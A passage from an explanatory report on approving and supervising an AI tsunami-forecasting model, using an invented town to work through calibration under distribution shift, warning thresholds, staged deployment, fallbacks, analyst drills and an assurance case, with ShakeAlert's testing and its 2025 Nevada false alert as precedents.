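The guarantee fails when the real event differs from the calibration data. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of difference. Under covariate shift, the inputs differ, for example because large earthquakes are more common in the calibration set than in nature. Under concept shift, the same input leads to a different outcome, for example when a landslide and an earthquake produce similar gauge records but different floods. An inaccurate simulator causes concept shift. If it makes every wave 20 per cent too low, a margin of 0.31 metres calibrated on simulated events will usually be too small for any real tsunami deeper than 1.55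 metres.

A developer can correct for a known difference between the calibration set and real events. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the developer must know or estimate how much more common each kind of event is in reality than in the calibration set. If outer-rise tsunamis are 5 per cent of the calibration events but 10 per cent of real ones, the developer gives them about twice the weight. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) describes a method that keeps its guarantee for a family of such differences that the developer specifies in advance.

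No method can protect against unforeseen differences. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) proves this for forecasts that a system issues one after another. If the data may change in an unknown way, no procedure can guarantee its error rate over time unless it allows unlimited ranges, because the changed process may produce a flood deeper than any finite limit the procedure gives. A forecast that the water may reach any depth is safe, but a town cannot plan an evacuation with it. A conformal guarantee based on simulations should therefore carry the same conditions as the model's declared input range.

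### The invented town's warning depth

The invented town should evacuate when the chance of at least 1 metre of water is above 2 per cent, but its model forecasts a single depth. The developer can convert one into the other if the spread of the forecast errors is known. Take a spread of 0.15 metres, which is what gauge noise would cause if all twenty gauges shared it. In a normal distribution, 2 per cent of values are more than 2.05 standard deviations above the centre, so:

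**warning depth = 1 − 2.05 × 0.15 = 0.69 metres**

The town therefore evacuates from a predicted depth of 0.69 metres instead of 1 metre. The warning depth changes with the probability threshold and, even more, with the spread:

| Evacuate when the chance exceeds | Spread 0.15 m | Spread 0.30 m | Spread 0.50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 m | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |
| 3% (with a cry wolf effect) | 0.72 m | 0.44 m | 0.06 m |
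| 2% | 0.69 m | 0.38 m | Any forecast |
| 0.2% (with a higher value on life) | 0.57 m | 0.14 m | Any forecast |

If the spread were half a metre, roughly GenTEW's average error after ten minutes, the town would have to evacuate after every forecast. That average includes very deep water, so GenTEW's error near 1 metre may be smaller, and a developer should measure it there.

The figure of 0.69 metres assumes that forecast errors are normally distributed, centred on zero and equally large at every depth near the threshold. Rare large errors, such as false steps at two gauges, happen more often than they would under a normal distribution. The figure also assumes that the spread includes every source of forecast error, but the 0.15 metres covers only gauge noise. Errors from the model and the simulator would add to it.

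Another assumption is that tsunamis just below 1 metre are as common as those just above it. Smaller tsunamis are usually more common, so a forecast of 0.69 metres is more often followed by a wave below 1 metre. If the smaller ones are four times as common, the chance of 1 metre or more at that forecast is only about 0.5 per cent, and the warning depth for a 2 per cent chance is 0.78 metres.

The table compares the three depths, with the earlier assumptions that one dangerous tsunami comes every ten years and that one in ten of them reaches between 1 and 1.25 metres:

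| Warning depth | Dangerous tsunamis missed through noise | Added false alarms, small tsunamis equally common | Added false alarms, four times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 m | 2.4% | None | None |
| 0.78 m | 0.2% | One in about 155 years | One in about 40 years |
| 0.69 m | 0.04% | One in about 100 years | One in about 25 years |

Warning from either 0.78 or 0.69 metres brings the misses from this noise well below the 1 per cent that the town allows its model. Even if small tsunamis are four times as common, warning from 0.69 metres costs about 85,000 dollars a year in extra evacuations and avoids losses of about 235,000. Most of this benefit comes from lowering the threshold to 0.78 metres. Lowering it further to 0.69 metres costs another 28,000 dollars a year and avoids losses of only 16,000, so a town would choose it if it puts a higher value on life than the 100 million dollars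 implies, or if it doubts that the spread is as small as 0.15 metres. The developer then has to repeat the noise tests with the chosen threshold, counting a miss whenever the forecast is below the threshold and the water reaches 1 metre.

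## Approving the model and supervising it in use

A warning centre can safely find out how a model behaves in operation by increasing the model's influence in steps. Good test results do not show this, because in a working centre data arrive late, software crashes and staff have only minutes to act. The centre should write down the criteria for each step before the model starts running, because staff will be tempted to explain away a bad result afterwards.

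### From shadow running to automatic use

In shadow running, the model receives the same live data as the operational system, but neither the public nor the duty analysts see its forecasts. The centre learns whether forecasts arrive on time, how often gauges drop out and whether ordinary noise causes false alarms. It learns very little about misses, because the invented town has only about a 10 per cent chance of a dangerous tsunami in any year.

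The rate of rare false alarms also takes a long time to measure. If the model raises none in T years, the upper limit on its false alarm rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 3/T a year. After one year without a false alarm, the rate could still be three a year, at a cost of 6 million dollars in evacuations.

The developer can learn more by adding simulated tsunamis to a copy of the live readings, so that the software has to process a dangerous event with that day's real noise, gaps and delays. The copy of the readings must have no connection to sirens or phones. In October 2023, a drill of the American earthquake warning system ShakeAlert set off loud phone alerts around San Francisco Bay at 3:19 a.m. instead of 10:19 a.m. According to SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026), the US Geological Survey (USGS) blamed a mix-up over time zones.

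For the invented town, the steps and criteria could look like this:

| Step | What the forecast may do | Criteria for starting |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Nothing | Full test record, including failed tests; no connection to public messages |
| Advisory use, only to add warnings | An analyst may evacuate the town because of it, but may not hold back or cancel a warning | One year of shadow running; forecast ready by minute 20 in 99% of live and added events; every false alarm explained |
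| Full advisory use | An analyst may also rely on it when deciding not to warn | At most 1% of dangerous tsunamis missed with realistic sensor errors, at 95% confidence; drills in which analysts receive wrong forecasts |
| Automatic use | It sets off the sirens | The same limit on misses without an analyst's help; a limit on false alarms; a tested way to cancel |

The centre should also write down when a model must be returned to the previous stage, such as after a false alarm that nobody can explain. Some models should never be used automatically. For example, if a tsunami analyst has even two minutes to look at a forecast, removing the analyst saves only those two minutes.

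### ShakeAlert's testing platform

ShakeAlert warns people in California, Oregon and Washington of earthquake shaking. It relies mainly on seismological formulas rather than neural networks, but it sends alerts automatically, so its approval process is a useful precedent. USGS and its partners introduced it slowly. They began testing a demonstration system in 2012, according to USGS's *ShakeAlert®*, and released a prototype to selected users in California in 2016. Public alerts began in October 2019.

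The ShakeAlert project tests each new version separately from code development, according to Cochran, Kohler and colleagues in *Earthquake Early Warning ShakeAlert System*. The new version runs for at least two weeks on servers that copy the operational ones and receive the same live data. It also processes recordings of more than 120 past events as if they were arriving live. These include West Coast earthquakes, as well as distant earthquakes, sensor calibrations, dead channels and other signals that software could mistake for an earthquake.

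The same recording can give slightly different results each time, because the software processes many stations in parallel. The testers therefore run four to eight copies and average the results. Most values vary by less than 5 per cent, but even a variation that small could change a tsunami forecast from 1.02 metres to 0.97 and cancel an evacuation.

Each replayed alert receives separate scores for the earthquake's magnitude, location and starting time:

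**score = 100% × (allowed error − actual error) / allowed error**

The allowed errors are 2 magnitude units, 100 kilometres and 15 seconds. A fourth score, worth a third of the total, measures how early the alert came. An alert counts as a useful match if all four scores are above zero. In one test on 40 historical earthquakes, the system produced 28 useful matches, sent four alerts too late and missed eight earthquakes.

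These tolerances are wide. Suppose the system estimates magnitude 6 for an earthquake of magnitude 5, places it 20 kilometres from its true position and gets the starting time wrong by three seconds. It would score 50, 80 and 80 per cent on these measures. With 90 per cent for speed, its total would be 77 per cent, even though the alert would cover far too large an area.

A tsunami centre could copy the replays, but it would have to choose its own tolerances and weights. One of the overall averages loses one percentage point for each false alert. In a single run of 40 earthquakes, a miss lowers that average by about two points, so a miss counts only about twice as much as a false alert. In the invented town, a miss counts 50 times as much as an evacuation.

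Cochran and colleagues give no fixed pass mark. The testers compare the new version with the one in service and recommend whether to install it. At the time, the replays did not include late data or failed stations, and the team planned to add both.

In July 2019, two large earthquakes near Ridgecrest, California, showed the consequences of weak testing. In the larger, magnitude 7.1 earthquake, only about 25 to 30 per cent of the places with strong shaking could have received a usable warning, and none of the measured places with even stronger shaking could have. McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues (2025), in *ShakeAlert® Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes*, attribute this partly to delayed data. The software also relied too heavily on the first few seconds of the signal at each station, which is too short a time to track a large earthquake as it grows. Earlier tests had concentrated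 on small and moderate earthquakes, and the few large ones in the test set had recordings from too few stations.

The project then enlarged the test set. Smith, Graves and McGuire (2026), in *Earthquake Early Warning Testing*, describe replays of large Japanese earthquakes and work on simulated ones for West Coast faults. Artificial sequences of earthquakes can reveal problems that single earthquakes do not. *Testing the ShakeAlert earthquake early warning system using synthesized earthquake sequences* reports that foreshocks close in time and place to a large earthquake could cause the system to miss it.

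Since 2022, the project has used two more measures. The first is the share of places with strong shaking that would get at least ten seconds' warning. The second falls when more alerts go to places that shake only weakly. A new version should improve the first in at least one important category without lowering the second much, so software that warned everyone would fail.

This rule compares a new version only with an existing one, so small losses can add up. If the invented town accepted ten updates that each raised the miss rate by 0.1 percentage points, the rate could rise from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent. The town also needs a fixed limit on the miss rate.

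Version 3, in service since March 2024, also sends alerts in two steps. For the first five seconds, an alert reaches only places within 100 kilometres, because early magnitude estimates tend to be too high. In a 2023 earthquake near Prattville, California, the estimate fell from 6.4 to 5.5 during those five seconds, which spared Sacramento an unnecessary alert. The pause does not stop every overestimate. In June 2026, people in Reno received an alert for a magnitude 5.6 earthquake more than 180 miles away (Palma, 2026, *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans*). A tsunami centre could similarly clear the beaches at once and wait for gauge data before evacuating streets further uphill.

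### The false alert of December 2025

Just after 8 a.m. on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert announced a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. The alert went to phones through the national emergency alert system, an app and the phones' own operating systems. USGS's *Post-ShakeAlert® Message Summary* (2025) lists warning times of about seven seconds for Carson City and twelve for Reno. The operations team lead told KQED that it was the first completely false alert caused by a problem in the field.

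The explanation changed over the following weeks. On the day of the false alert, the ShakeAlert team thought a software error might be responsible. According to SFist, the director of the Nevada Seismological Laboratory later suggested a faulty power system at one station. In January, USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) described false readings from five stations. Three came from a communications fault between Reno and the processing centres, one from a broken seismometer and one from local noise at a station in a town. A power fault could have caused the communications fault, but USGS does not mention one.

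USGS writes that its safeguards "proved insufficient" but does not name the check that failed. The minimum of four sensors, which ShakeAlert's chief scientist describes in FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025), evidently did not prevent the alert. A minimum like this works well only if sensors fail independently. If they do, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of a false reading in any minute, the chance that four particular sensors all give one in the same minute is one in a trillion. But if three of them share a link that produces false readings with the same one in 1,000 chance, the chance for all four rises to at least one in a million.

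If the software had counted the three stations behind the faulty link as one source, it would have had only three sources, too few for an alert. But this rule would delay real alerts wherever many stations share a link. The software could also check whether working stations near the supposed epicentre recorded nothing. USGS does not say whether it used either check.

In January, USGS was still changing how the software recognises and processes false triggers. In March 2026, its automatic detection system reported several more earthquakes that had not happened, with magnitudes from 3.2 to 3.8, though no phone alarms went off. These false reports may have had a different cause, so they don't show whether the changes worked.

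Staff on watch checked the December data only after the alert had gone out, and then deleted the event from the USGS website. USGS's *Errata for Latest Earthquakes* describes an earlier case in which a software fault kept the delete messages from reaching subscribers. A warning centre should therefore test its cancellation message as thoroughly as its warning.

### Checks while the model runs

The centre's software has to check the gauges for faults such as stuck values before every forecast. Nevada's false alert shows that the software should also count how many separate connections report a signal, rather than how many sensors do. In the invented town, ten gauges share each cable, so agreement among gauges on one cable is weak evidence that a signal is real. Data from the other cable or from seismometers on land would confirm it much better.

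The software also has to recognise events outside the declared input range. It can compare the earthquake's estimated position, depth and magnitude with the written limits, but quick estimates may be wrong. It should therefore also compare the gauge readings with the training scenario that fits them best:

**mismatch = sum over all gauges of ((reading − scenario) / 0.03)²**

Here 0.03 metres is the standard deviation of the gauge noise. If the scenario matches the real wave and the errors are independent, the mismatch for twenty gauges averages about 20 and exceeds 45 about once in 1,000 events. If a landslide produces readings that differ from the best scenario by 0.1 metres at five gauges, this adds about 56 to the mismatch, and the software rejects the forecast. A false jump of 0.3 metres in one gauge's reading adds 100, so the software also rejects the forecast in that case.

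The same check would usually fail to detect a tide error of 0.02 metres at all twenty gauges, which adds only about 9, even though this error is one of the main causes of the model's misses. No stored scenario fits a real wave exactly, so the developer has to set the limit using scenarios that the model did not train on.

A model may need separate limits on its use in some areas. About 70 per cent of false and missed earthquake alerts in California come from events around the Mendocino Triple Junction, where three tectonic plates meet off the northern coast, according to Cal OES's *California Earthquake Early Warning Business Plan Update* (2026). A tsunami centre that finds errors concentrated in one area like this can exclude that area from the model's declared range until it has better sensors there.

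An event outside the range may be the largest tsunami in centuries, so the centre must never stay silent because a forecast was rejected. The fallback has to take over, and if it cannot handle the event either, the centre should issue a warning.

WMO recommends physics-based models for judging whether an AI forecast is scientifically plausible. Some physical checks need only a short calculation. For example, a tsunami travels at about √(g × h), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the water depth. In water 2,000 metres deep, that is about 140 metres per second, so a wave needs about 24 minutes to cross 200 kilometres. A forecast that it will cross that distance in ten minutes must be wrong.

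A full physical forecast is a stronger check if it uses different data. One ShakeAlert algorithm estimates magnitude from satellite positioning data, which travel over largely separate connections from the seismic data. At Ridgecrest, the positioning data arrived normally while the seismic data were late. But the algorithm starts only after the seismic software has detected an earthquake, so if that software detects nothing, neither produces a forecast. An assessor should look for dependencies like this in any fallback.

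The second method can also work differently from the first. Cochran, Saunders and colleagues (2026), in *APPLES-to-APPLES*, describe software that forecasts shaking directly from measured ground motion, without first estimating the earthquake's position and magnitude. A mistake in either estimate would therefore not affect its forecast.

### A fallback that is ready in time

Suppose the first dangerous wave reaches the invented town 50 minutes after the earthquake. People need 25 minutes to reach safety, and the warning takes three minutes to reach them, so the centre must decide by minute 22. Its current method, which uses seismometers and a database of stored scenarios, will be the fallback.

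| Minutes after the earthquake | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 | Fallback forecast ready |
| 20 | Model forecast ready |
| 22 | Last moment to decide |
| 25 | Warning reaches the public |
| 50 | First dangerous wave arrives |

If the centre started a six-minute physical simulation only after the model failed at minute 20, the warning would reach people at minute 29, four minutes too late. The fallback simulation therefore has to run alongside the model every time. Because it does not need the gauges, it would also work if both cables were lost.

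If the fallback's forecast at minute 3 is 1 metre or more, the town should evacuate at once. Waiting for the model would use up 17 minutes that people could spend walking uphill.

### When the model and the fallback disagree

Suppose the fallback forecasts 0.5 metres and the model forecasts 1.3. The town should act on the more severe forecast, because a missed hazard would do much more harm than an evacuation. Averaging the two would give 0.9 metres, which would mean no evacuation, but averaging makes little sense if one method has failed, because it mixes a good forecast with a bad one.

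This raises false alarms, because either method can now cause one. Suppose that both methods have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.15 metres, and that these errors are independent:

| True depth | One method forecasts at least 1 m | At least one of two does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 m (harmless) | 16% | 29% |
| 1.15 m (dangerous) | 84% | 97% |

Taking the more severe of the two methods' forecasts nearly doubles false alarms for the smaller wave and cuts misses of the larger one from 16 to 3 per cent. Adding a third method with the same accuracy would raise the false alarms to 40 per cent. If the methods always made the same errors, the second method would neither add false alarms nor prevent misses.

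After testing the combination, the centre can raise the warning depth slightly if there are too many false alarms. It also needs a rule for cancelling warnings. A low forecast from one method should not cancel a warning that the other triggered. The centre should wait for measurements near the coast before cancelling, as the Italian centre did with its alert in October 2026.

### What a person can review in the time available

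In areas with many sensors, ShakeAlert usually publishes its first alert four to six seconds after an earthquake begins. People then need 5 to 15 seconds to drop to the floor and take cover. Waiting for an analyst to read a screen would use up most of the warning time, so for earthquakes, staff can only approve the rules beforehand and check the result afterwards.

In the invented town, an analyst has two minutes between the model's forecast and the deadline. Nobody can work out that quickly why a neural network has forecast 0.8 metres, but the analyst can answer a few prepared questions, such as whether both cables are working, whether the event is inside the declared range and whether the fallback forecast agrees. If the analyst has not answered by minute 22, the software should send the warning whenever either forecast is at or above the threshold. Otherwise, an analyst busy on the telephone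 could cause a missed warning.

WMO makes experts responsible for AI output, but that rule is not evidence of how often they notice a wrong forecast. The tsunami studies discussed so far don't provide that evidence either, because they tested models without an analyst. Automation bias may be especially hard to avoid in tsunami warning. With one dangerous tsunami every ten years, an analyst may see only three in a career, too few to learn from experience when to distrust the model.

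A centre can measure over-reliance in drills. Suppose the invented town's analysts receive 20 forecasts that are deliberately too low, mixed with correct ones, and reject 14 of the 20. If they also caught 70 per cent of the model's real errors, the miss rate would fall from the 2.5 per cent found in the combined noise test to 0.75 per cent. But with only 20 wrong forecasts in the drill, the true share caught could be as low as 49 per cent, which would leave a miss rate of about 1.3 per cent. The centre could not yet claim that its analysts bring the model within the 1 per cent limit.

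During the drill, a second group of analysts should handle the same events without the model. If that group catches more of the dangerous tsunamis, the model is making analysts worse at detecting them. The centre should also count correct forecasts that analysts reject, because too little trust in the model can also cause missed tsunamis. Even good results may overstate how well analysts would perform in a real event, since people expect tricks in a drill. Analysts also cannot catch an error that leaves no trace in the data, such as a small error shared by all the gauges.

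### Changes after approval

Approval applies to one version of the model, with stated sensors and software. Small changes elsewhere can still cause a false alarm. In June 2017, researchers corrected the location of a 1925 earthquake in a database, and the automatic systems sent out an alert for a magnitude 6.8 earthquake in southern California. Route Fifty's *Automation error sends tremors through California* (2017) reports that the alert carried a date in 2025. The centre should therefore decide in advance which tests each kind of change requires:

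| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retraining the model, even on better data | All accuracy, noise, worst-case and calibration tests, on new scenarios; then shadow running |
| Replacing a gauge with an identical one | Its noise, clock and units; one replayed event |
| New type or position of gauge | Noise and missing-gauge tests; all tests if the model needs retraining |
| New tide prediction or other processing of the readings | All replays, because the model's input changes |
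| New warning depth | Misses and false alarms, with sensor errors |
| New computer or operating system | Replays with identical input; timing; at least two weeks on live data |
| Message software or database | A full test from forecast to phone, including cancellation, on a closed system |

The table separates routine repairs from other changes because sensor networks need maintenance too often for any centre to repeat every test each time. Cal OES reports that about 30 per cent of California's early-warning stations need maintenance each month, from software updates to replacing cut cables. But adding stations can change a forecast as much as new code does. *Shakealert Earthquake Early Warning* (Lux, Smith and McGuire, 2025) describes a version in which one algorithm gained stations from another network, and the project tested the added stations as part of the new software.

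The previous approved version should stay installed so that staff can return to it within minutes. They should practise this, since an old version may no longer work with a new data format.

### Recording incidents

ShakeAlert sent the Nevada alert and automatically produced a summary of it about five minutes later. Staff review such summaries before publication if the earthquake's estimated magnitude is 4.0 or more, but USGS generally does not review those for smaller earthquakes. After an earlier alert that covered too large an area, USGS removed one station from the system, published an explanation and set up a working group to recommend changes before the next update.

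The hypothetical town should save the readings exactly as they arrived, including delays and gaps, because a cleaned record may not reproduce the fault. It should also save the software version, both forecasts, what the analyst saw and the time of each decision. The record should include near misses, such as a wrong forecast that the fallback corrected. Explanations for the Nevada alert changed, which is a good reason to treat the first diagnosis as provisional.

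Each incident should become a new test event. Even if the developer retrains the model on that incident, the test can still show whether the fault has returned. Records kept outside the warning centre help other centres learn from the same failure. *Incident 1303* in the AI Incident Database, for example, covers the Nevada alert.

### The invented town's assurance case

The developer can now bring the evidence together in an assurance case. Its main claim is that the model is accurate enough within its declared input range to support the decision whether to evacuate. All the results are invented.

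| Supporting claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The scenarios cover the earthquakes that threaten the town | A geologist's review of all known sources | Holds; landslides are outside the range |
| With exact readings, the model misses at most 1% of dangerous tsunamis | None missed in 480 simulated events; upper limit 0.6% | Holds if the simulator is accurate and the events are independent |
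| Real tsunamis confirm this | Three forecast correctly; upper limit 63% | Not shown |
| With the specified sensor errors, the model still misses at most 1% | 2.5% missed | Fails |
| No permitted combination of errors hides a tsunami of 1.5 m or more | The worst case hides almost 1.7 m | Fails |
| The warning depth corresponds to a 2% chance of danger | 0.78 m, by calculation | Open until the noise tests are repeated |
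| Analysts catch enough wrong forecasts | 14 of 20 in drills | Not shown |
| The fallback works in time without the gauges | Ready at minute 3 in every replay | Holds |

The main claim fails, mostly because of errors that gauges share. The tide error alone causes the model to miss 2.0 per cent of dangerous tsunamis. If the developer had wrongly treated the tide error as independent between gauges, that error and the gauge noise together would have appeared to cause the model to miss only about 0.6 per cent, and the model would have seemed to pass this part of the test.

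The town can still approve a narrower use, in which the model may add a warning but never prevent one. The town still evacuates whenever the present method triggers a warning, and it also evacuates if the model forecasts a dangerous wave, so a tsunami is missed only if both methods fail. In the earlier comparison, only two of the 480 tsunamis were missed by both methods. If the combination does as well with realistic sensor errors, the miss rate falls from 2.5 to about 0.4 per cent.

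With one dangerous tsunami every ten years, this avoids losses of about 210,000 dollars a year. In the noise tests, the model raised a false alarm in 0.5 per cent of harmless tsunamis. At that rate, five harmless offshore earthquakes a year would add evacuations costing about 50,000 dollars a year. The town could not claim to meet its 1 per cent limit, because with two misses in 480, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 1.3 per cent. It could claim that the model misses no tsunami that the present method would have caught, as long as analysts are not swayed by a low forecast.

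To reduce that risk, the screen should show the model's forecast only when it calls for a warning. Analysts might still take the absence of a forecast as a sign of safety, so the drills also have to test for this. The software should also hide the forecast when the near cable is lost or the event is outside the declared range.

The approval could read, "For one year after shadow running, duty analysts may use version 1 to start an evacuation, but not to delay, reduce or cancel one." The official responsible for the town's warnings should sign both the approval and the list of failed claims. Before asking for full advisory use, the developer has to make the changes that the noise sensitivity record requires and repeat the tests on new scenarios with the chosen warning depth. The town also needs evidence from outside the gauge network to deal with the worst-case errors.
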